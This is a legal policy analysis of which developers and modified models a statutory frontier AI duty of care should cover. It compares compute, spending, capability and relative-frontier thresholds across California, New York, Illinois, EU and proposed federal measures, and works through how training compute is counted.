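# Which developers and modified models a statutory frontier AI duty of care should cover

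## What a coverage clause does and where the law stands

A coverage clause is the set of definitions that determines which people and things a statute applies to. In a law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day), the clause must identify both the models and the developers responsible for them. Most US bills do this by the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and many add a test of the developer's spending or revenue. The clause must also address what happens after release, when other people copy the model, change it or train new models on its outputs.

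State legislators have so far enacted such clauses only in laws about disclosure, reporting and audits. Developers would have greater obligations under a duty of care, so it would matter more which developers and models the clause covers.

### What a duty of care is

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to prevent harm to others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, and surgeons owe one to their patients. A court decides whether care was reasonable by comparing what the defendant did with what a careful person in the same position would have done, rather than by checking a list of required steps. A defendant who took proper precautions has not breached the duty, even if harm followed. In an ordinary negligence claim, the court makes this comparison after the injury, and the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty, breached it and so caused the damage.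 Judges developed most of these rules case by case, and an injured person can bring such a claim against an AI developer without a statute about AI.

A legislature that creates a statutory duty decides in advance who owes it and which harms it concerns, and can let a public official enforce it before anyone is hurt. The fullest American example for frontier AI is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which never became law. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and some other similarly grave harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.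 The state's Attorney General could have sued for damages or a court order, and could have sought civil penalties for a violation that had not yet hurt anyone but posed an imminent threat to public safety.

SB 1047 also listed factors for courts to consider when judging whether a developer had been careful: the quality of its written safety protocol, whether it followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor was conclusive. The bill's duties added to existing law, so a developer outside the coverage clause would still have faced ordinary negligence claims. Covered developers could not have used their terms of service to avoid liability, because the bill voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation onto customers in exchange for access to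 the developer's products.

### How a model comes to exist and changes hands

A frontier model starts with pre-training. The developer feeds a large body of text, code and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until it predicts the data well. The result is a foundation model, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines by its broad training data, general output and adaptability to a wide range of tasks. Pre-training uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Those chips often belong to a cloud company, so a second party can be involved from the start. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model and to assess whether they meant to train one.

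Next, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on smaller, selected data, or with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Other people can also fine-tune the model if they have its weights or if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. Their purposes are mostly harmless, such as teaching the model the vocabulary of tax law, but fine-tuning can also remove the refusals the developer trained into it.

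How a developer releases a model determines how much control it keeps. If it offers the model through an interface, the weights stay on servers it controls, and it can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Customers can still change what the model can do, without changing its weights, by connecting it to tools, data or other software. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and modify them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Illinois Act's term "deploy" covers both routes, because it includes making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software.

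In distillation, someone trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce outputs collected from an existing model. They do not need the original weights. Access through an interface can be enough, and they may be acting against the developer's wishes. The new model has its own weights rather than copies of the original's, and its training compute is counted separately and may be much lower. Yet it may have acquired some of the abilities that made the original worth regulating.

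Suppose a large laboratory trains a frontier model and publishes the weights. A start-up fine-tunes them on chemistry papers, a software company connects the result to laboratory equipment, and a fourth firm distils the whole product into a small model that runs on a laptop. If a user of the small model then makes a weapon, each company can blame another. Under the definitions now in force, only the laboratory's status is clear. California's current frontier law, SB 53, binds whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), and the laboratory plainly did. The fourth firm also trained a model, but probably not one large enough to count. The start-up's position depends on how the statute treats fine-tuning. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or otherwise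 materially modify frontier models to check whether New York's similar law applies to them.

### The two errors

A coverage clause can bind people who pose little risk. SB 1047 defined a covered model by computing power and cost and did not require the model to be a general-purpose one. A company that trained an enormous weather-forecasting model could have owed duties about weapons and cyberattacks, though its model could not contribute to either. The later state laws cover only foundation models, which excludes the weather model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes SB 53's thresholds as designed to reach the largest developers while sparing smaller companies and less capable systems. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state that do academic research. But a fixed threshold can still come to cover low-risk developers as the technology advances.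 *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, raises the possibility that models at today's threshold will run for months without serious incident while the frontier moves to ten times the compute.

The clause can also miss developers who pose a great deal of risk. A small company could train a specialised biology model with a fraction of the threshold compute, and that model could give real help to someone designing a pathogen. Governor Gavin Newsom raised this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning in a passage quoted by CSIS that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous or worse. A year later, the California Legislature accepted in the findings of *California SB 53*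 (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may call for more legislation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also reports that critics worry about thresholds creating a "regulatory cliff", with companies staying just under the compute threshold or arranging their business to avoid the revenue threshold.

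Both errors are more serious under a duty of care than under a disclosure law. A company that a disclosure law covers by mistake has to write and publish some documents. Under a duty of care, it would face penalties for breaching a standard whose exact content a court settles afterwards. Leaving out a dangerous developer is also worse, because the state gives up its chance to act before anyone is hurt. Ordinary negligence law would still apply, but a small company is unlikely to have the money to compensate the victims of a mass-casualty event. Nearly all the enacted wording comes from transparency statutes, and wording that works tolerably there may therefore be a poor fit for a duty of care.

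### Four state measures

California's two chambers passed SB 1047 on August 28 and 29, 2024, and Newsom vetoed it in September. He then commissioned an expert study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Newsom signed a later bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirements for a shutdown capability and yearly audits, as well as its obligations before training begins. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they identify and manage catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and they may not retaliate against employees who raise concerns.

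New York briefly came closer to a duty of care. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Future of Privacy Forum classifies this ban as strict liability, though "unreasonable risk" is a negligence term. Hochul had signed on condition that lawmakers amend the Act, and the amended version of March 27, 2026 contains neither the ban nor the original audit requirement. Cooley says the amended Act closely matches SB 53.

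Illinois restored the audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including its requirement that developers follow their own published frameworks. That requirement governs conduct as well as paperwork, but the developer writes the framework. A developer that promises only modest precautions and takes them should be able to show the auditor that it met this requirement, even if a court would find those precautions unreasonable.

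The dates, deadlines and penalties below come from the text of SB 1047 and from Future of Privacy Forum, Cooley, and Levi and colleagues.

| Measure | History | In force | Deadline for reporting a safety incident | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Passage August 2024; veto September 2024 | Never | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% for later violations |
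| SB 53 (California) | Signature September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signature December 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signature July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | $1 million, then $3 million |

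The three enacted laws require disclosure, incident reporting and, in Illinois, audits, but none imposes a general duty of care. The findings in California's SB 53 state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but those findings are not binding. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the enacted laws' approach on the ground that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a better argument against detailed technical rules than against a standard of reasonable care, which courts can apply to new facts. A duty of care still faces political obstacles, since CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have passed.

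Massachusetts may be the next state to act. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes a state Senate provision under which outside organisations would assess the catastrophic risks of leading laboratories' frontier models at least every 120 days and publish the findings. The evaluators would examine the danger of the model itself, whatever the developer's own guidelines promised, but the state could not use the results to halt development. This too would fall short of a duty of care. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), the House version has no such provision, and negotiators from the two chambers had not settled their differences by early December 2026. The bill lapses if they do not agree by January 5, 2027.

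Congress has enacted nothing comparable, but members have circulated several drafts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House proposal that would displace state AI laws for three years. In September, senators were discussing a federal duty of care for AI developers, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft under discussion would also override state AI laws.

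## Choosing whether the model, the company or the capability triggers the duty

A drafter first has to decide which fact brings a developer under the duty. That fact can concern how the developer built the model, what the model can do, how many people use it, or the company itself. The choice also determines when the duty can begin. A developer knows its budget before training, but it learns what the model can do only during or after training, and it can count users only once people are using the model. SB 1047 imposed some obligations before training, which a statute can do only if developers know by then whether it covers them.

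### Four kinds of threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts thresholds into four kinds. Developer-level thresholds use facts about the organisation, such as its number of employees. Cost-level thresholds use the money or training compute that went into the model. Model-level thresholds use properties of the finished model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Impact-level thresholds use the model's reach, such as its number of commercial users.

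The group advised legislators to start from the purpose of the law. An exemption by headcount or revenue suits a law meant to protect start-ups, while test results suit one meant to stop people misusing dangerous capabilities. By that reasoning, a duty to prevent catastrophic harm should use model-level thresholds. The group considered risk evaluations and measures of downstream impact promising but not yet fully workable, because experts have not agreed on which evaluations to trust and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people run it.

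The group advised against generic developer-level thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might also count as small by headcount. The same test could cover a huge company from another industry that was only experimenting with AI. These objections apply to ordinary measures of business size and are weaker against a measure of AI spending.

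The group found both strengths and weaknesses in training compute, by far the most common metric in existing AI policy. Developers can estimate it before training, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to check it. But models that handle different kinds of data use vastly different amounts, and compute doesn't measure how widely people will use a model. The group concluded that compute should never be the only test and works best as an easy first screen.

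Someone also has to be able to check whether the duty covers a developer. The group pointed to earlier AI rules in New York as a warning. If companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, the result can be widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders see no filing and cannot tell whether one was required. Compute thresholds also have this problem in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which compares policy in the EU, the US and the UK, finds that all three rely on figures the developers report themselves.

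### Training compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for using compute in this limited way. Their argument depends on a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute generally predict their data better, and models that predict better tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm, because criminals can put them to worse uses and more people rely on them. These correlations are all loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

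Heim and Koessler favour training compute as the trigger for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it before training starts from the model's design and the quantity of data, and has good reason to, since they estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $70 million. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less useful, but cutting compute makes the model weaker. Heim and Koessler would therefore have regulators use compute to find the models worth examining, then test what those models can do before deciding which safeguards to require. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks the concentration of a contaminant before starting a thorough ecological risk assessment.

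The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that the connection between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, so compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler conceded the uncertainty but replied that a threshold used as a filter does not have to measure risk precisely, and that any weakening of the connection would probably be gradual.

OpenAI's o1, a new kind of model released in September 2024, soon tested that expectation. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering, and also released a far smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. o1 also performed better when it had more time to work on a question,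 and computing done at that stage is not training compute. By mid-2025 nearly all the other leading developers had copied the method. Caputo (2025) sees growing evidence that the period of ever-larger pre-training is ending, with serious consequences for rules that assume it will continue.

Hooker's objection holds for small models, but a compute filter still works for the largest ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expected the most powerful models of the next few years to pass any compute threshold drawn in 2025. The filter should therefore catch each leading developer's biggest model, but it can miss smaller, highly capable models released beside it. Outsiders may also be unable to tell which models pass the threshold. OpenAI, for example, never made clear whether o1 had crossed 10^26 operations.

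Heim and Koessler add that the cruder the metric, the less burdensome and more provisional the obligations that depend on it should be. They also think tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, should not depend on compute at all. A statutory duty of care is partly tort law, so a compute threshold suits it less well than it suits a reporting rule. But this mismatch matters less because reasonable care varies with the danger. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold but poses little risk can satisfy the duty with modest precautions, whereas a fixed list of safeguards would apply to it in full. And if the statute leaves existing negligence law alone, as SB 1047 did, the threshold mainly determines which developers the Attorney General can act against before anyone is hurt, which is close to the screening role Heim and Koessler had in mind.

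### Capabilities and distance from the frontier

A compute threshold selects models by how much computation was used to train them, although the law is meant to address what they do. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticizes US security policy on this ground, because the policy aimed to prevent harmful effects but defined the frontier by training compute, cluster size and chip performance. A statute could instead name a dangerous capability and cover, for example, any model that would substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

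*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers capabilities a better proxy for risk than compute, and easier to assess than risk itself. The most direct test would be a limit on risk, like the one in US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The paper considers estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to settle decisions in this way. Under a duty of care, a court would consider such estimates anyway, because how likely and how severe the harm was helps determine whether the developer was careful. If coverage also depended on the level of risk, the parties would have to litigate much of the negligence case just to find out whether the statute applied.

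Capability triggers also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, finding one would bring them under regulation, and the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks. Dangerous abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A drafter could weaken the incentive to avoid testing by covering any model whose dangerous abilities a competent test would have revealed, whether or not the developer ran one. The statute or an agency would then have to specify the test, and experts do not yet agree on one.

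Other definitions set the threshold relative to the best existing models, so it moves as they improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it trails the best by "no more than a year" across a wide range of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, suggests a relative threshold based on compute, which would cover any system within a factor of ten of the highest-compute model at the time.

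A legislature would not have to amend these definitions whenever the technology advanced, but somebody would have to take the measurements. For the one-year test, they would have to choose the benchmarks, decide how to combine the scores, run the tests on every serious developer's models and determine when the best model reached each level. A developer cannot do this reliably for itself, because it does not know what its rivals are about to release and it would be deciding whether the duty applied to it.

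An agency or an independent evaluator could apply a relative test and publish a list of covered models. The EU already has part of such a system. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but regulators may also consider benchmark results and numbers of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to risky models below that threshold. A US state that wanted a relative test would need to create something similar.

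Under a relative test, which compares a model with other models, a model could drop out of the duty of care because a competitor released a better one, even though it remained just as useful to a criminal. Relative tests are therefore better suited to one-off obligations at release, such as publishing a safety report, than to a continuing duty over a model that people still use. A drafter who wanted a relative test could specify that a model stays covered once it qualifies.

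### Covering the company

Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, would tie the duty to the company. Their sample clause covers any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models counts towards the total. They offer the figure as an illustration and suggest counting only compute spending as an alternative.

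Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might guard a training method so badly that a foreign adversary steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also run dozens of small models together as one system. Rules about individual large models would not cover these failures, and they also need a test for when a modified model becomes a new one. A company-based law can avoid that question by requiring the company to report regularly on all the models it is training, storing or deploying. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the leading companies to change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to revise a company-based trigger less often.

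Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than pharmaceuticals. Many US banks face different rules according to their size, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators approve individual products, because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after the manufacturer ships it. Ball and Ramakrishnan are also wary of regulating particular uses of AI, since that burdens far more people. They say that under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, an employer that merely advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment of the algorithm's impact.

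A duty of care fits the company-based approach well because negligence law judges conduct, such as careless vetting or poor security. The duty would also cover a large developer's small models without anyone having to calculate their compute.

A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the law can already treat related companies as one, for example through common-control tests in banking, and that the attempt would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. They reply that the biggest spenders would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. The California working group's DeepSeek example illustrates the problem,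 because a $1 billion spending threshold gives no protection against a cheap model that turns out to be dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise in which one model above a compute or cost threshold would bring its developer under the law, and the obligations would then apply to all of that developer's risky activities. This would suit a duty of care well because developers would know early whether the statute covered them, and covered developers would owe care over their smaller models too. It would still leave out developers that never train a model above the threshold.

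### Small specialised models

Newsom objected to SB 1047 because smaller, specialised models may be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that objection applies to a spending trigger as much as to a compute trigger. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could present significant risks. They look to other regulation to deal with part of the problem, and never meant a compute threshold to be a complete scheme. On this view, the drafter should keep the general threshold and add a second, narrower trigger, such as a lower threshold for models trained on biological data or a power for an agency to designate a particular model after testing it.

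Ball and Ramakrishnan are less hopeful about a world in which dangerous abilities have spread widely. Strict controls on possessing or using powerful models would then threaten personal liberty and probably would not work without close international coordination, even though they might seem necessary. Ball and Ramakrishnan would put money into making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models for defence.

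Newsom's point is a good reason to add a route into coverage for small, dangerous models, but a weak reason to exempt the largest developers from a duty. He did not treat it as decisive a year later, when he signed SB 53, which also leaves out small specialised models, though it requires less of the developers it covers.

### The triggers in the 2026 federal texts

Members of Congress have tried more than one of these approaches. The most detailed published text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, combines a compute trigger with tests of company size. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues in July. The three tiers below follow the bill and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Revenue and spending cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates. Each tier also carries the duties of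 the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
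| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed outside body for continuing assessment of its precautions |

This is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's compromise but sets a lower spending figure for the middle tier. A company that spends $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year, a third of the amount in their sample clause. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin, in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, defended the spending test as a way to avoid treating every developer alike and to protect smaller innovators.

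The bill comes closest to a duty of care in its top tier, where the outside body must assess whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Courts do a similar weighing in negligence cases. A developer in the lowest tier faces no such assessment, however dangerous its model, although the Secretary of Commerce could restrict any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

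The FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors also led a June discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. That draft opened with a title on frontier AI governance, and Roll Call reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks later and is the sponsors' more recent choice of trigger.

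Anthropic's own bill defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine The New American. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. Because these figures only describe the harm, a drafter who borrowed them would still have to identify which developers must guard against it.

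The Senate negotiators want an explicit duty of care. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that their proposal would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters adds that the senators were debating whether the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill by mid-September, but on September 14 Stan found that the negotiators had still published no text.

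The proposal appears to use a capability trigger. Stan reports that it would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with such models. "Most advanced" is a relative test, so a fourth company could not tell whether its model met it until someone had compared that model with those of the other three. The negotiators were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. The government could also keep a list of covered models if it runs the tests, but if developers run their own, each will also be deciding whether the duty applies to it.

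## Setting a compute threshold and counting towards it

A drafter who uses training compute as all or part of the trigger has to pick a threshold and decide which operations count towards it. The three state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations and contain a single sentence about how to count them. The lack of detail matters mainly for models close to the threshold, where two engineers counting in good faith could disagree about whether the developer owes the duty.

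### Two ways to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, while a chip's performance is the number of operations it can do per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running at that rate for a week would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so reaching 10^26 would take about 530,000 chip-weeks.

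Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, describe two ways of estimating the total. One starts from the model. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters (its weights) on every token of text, the usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. To predict the next token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations each, for a total of about six per parameter for every training token. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the threshold.

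Many large models use a "mixture of experts" rather than a dense design. Each token passes through only part of the network, and the formula counts only the parameters active for that token. If the model above used 100 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, training it on the same data would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations. That is far below the American threshold and just above the European one.

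The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer runs 25,000 chips for 120 days, or about 10.4 million seconds. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and utilisation is 40%. The total is 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

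The two methods can give different totals for the same run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. If they do this throughout, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A run of 0.8 × 10^26 operations by the first formula is then about 1.07 × 10^26 if every operation the chips performed is counted. The state laws do not specify a method.

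In 2024 Heim and Koessler found no standard method for counting compute either. They recommended guidance from the Frontier Model Forum and thought the details were not critical, because the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a reporting rule aimed at the leading laboratories, but under a duty of care, a defendant just above the threshold would have a strong financial reason to contest every assumption in the count. A drafter can prevent most of these disputes by putting a formula in the statute or requiring an agency to publish one.

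### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. By public estimates, the largest models of the time had used a few times 10^25 operations, so the order mainly targeted the next generation. It also set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

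By then California legislators had already borrowed the number. The law firm Foley (2024) noted that SB 1047's threshold mirrored the one in the order. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* analyses an early version of the bill that could also cover models that had not passed 10^26. The final bill dropped this second route and added a cost test. Legislators narrowed SB 53 in a similar way. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* analysis lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

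New York, Illinois and the federal FRONTIER Act then used the same figure. None of them kept the lower threshold for biological models, although it would have answered part of Newsom's objection about small specialised models. A legislature that adopts 10^26 for a duty of care is using a figure that federal officials chose for a reporting rule. SB 53's findings do not explain why regulation should begin there, and Heim and Koessler think the risk at different levels of compute is too uncertain for anyone to derive the right number.

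The EU's threshold of 10^25 is ten times lower and has a different legal effect, since a model above it is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that a provider may contest the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, points out that this figure, too, reflects the technology of 2023.

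| Rule | Threshold | Effect of passing it | What counts besides the original training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the federal government | Not specified |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Coverage | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | Coverage | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications |
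| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest | Activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including synthetic data generation |

South Korea also has a national threshold in force. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the decree under it sets the compute test for safety obligations at 10^26. Britain has no statutory figure. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that used training compute as one of several criteria for "critical AI".

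If the main worry is covering harmless models, a presumption of coverage that developers can contest would suit a duty of care better than a fixed threshold. The developer of a very large but harmless model could present its evidence and leave the regime. Like any risk-based trigger, the presumption would lead to an early dispute about risk, so a drafter would do better to have an agency hear such challenges in advance.

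### What goes into the total

The compute total under SB 53 includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is covered.

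Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training compute, so it gives no basis for a threshold on pre-training and fine-tuning combined. They also say fine-tuning adds little, usually around 1% of pre-training compute and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. And developers fine-tune the same model many times, often outside the company that trained it, so measuring compute each time is impractical.

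The second of these arguments is weaker now than when Heim and Koessler made it, because reasoning models have since shown how much a developer can gain from large-scale reinforcement learning. A rule that excluded this stage would give developers a reason to move compute into it. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Their practical objection is stronger when someone else does the fine-tuning, because the modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used. For a developer's own models, SB 53's cumulative rule is the better choice.

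The rule does not specify whether to count the computing used to write trial answers in reinforcement learning. The model writes many of these answers to be scored, which can take a large share of the computing. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes this work, but a developer that counted only the computing used to adjust the weights would report a smaller total. A drafter should mention trial answers expressly.

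A cumulative total also grows for as long as the developer keeps improving the model, so a model could pass the threshold months after release without outsiders being able to tell. Under a disclosure law, this means a late report, but under a duty of care, the parties could dispute whether the developer owed the duty when it made the decision that led to the harm. The statute could start the duty when the developer knows, or should know, that the total will pass the threshold.

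**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have generated. The EU counts the computing used to produce this data, while the American texts do not mention it. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating 10 trillion tokens with a dense trillion-parameter model would take 2 × 10^25 operations. That is twice the EU threshold but a fifth of the American one.

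Under SB 53, a developer could argue that the compute used to generate training data does not count because it came before "the original training run". Counting that compute would capture a real source of the model's ability, but the developer may have bought the data or used it for several models. A workable rule would count the compute the developer used to generate data for the model in question and exclude data it obtained ready-made. That rule would not settle how to treat data that comes from a frontier model and passes on its abilities. Technology's Legal Edge explains that, for distilled and compressed models, the EU guidelines also count the original model's compute.

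**Failed runs.** Training sometimes goes wrong, and the developer discards the recent work and returns to an earlier saved copy of the weights. None of the American definitions covers the compute used for the discarded work. It should not count, because the threshold is meant to indicate what a model can do and the discarded work contributed nothing to the finished model. But a developer could call a run a failure and still reuse its weights or the data it produced, so the exclusion should apply only when none of the discarded work went into the final model.

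Developers can make a new model by averaging the weights of several models or combining parts of them. The new model's compute total should include every contributing training run once. Suppose three teams start from a base model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, each adds 10^25 operations of further training, and the developer merges the results. Counting each run once gives 1.1 × 10^26. Counting the base run three times, once for each team's model, gives 2.7 × 10^26, although nobody performed that many operations. Counting only the merging gives a total close to zero.

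According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), known ways of staying below compute thresholds include reusing components from existing models and expanding a smaller model into a larger one. SB 53's reference to "a preceding foundation model" should cover a developer that expands its own model, but it fits a merger of several predecessors less well because it refers to only one.

### Planned and unfinished runs

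A duty of care should cover some decisions a developer makes before training ends, such as how to protect the weights from theft. California and New York cover such decisions by defining a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. A developer that plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations is therefore covered from the day training starts, though the model will not pass the threshold until near the end.

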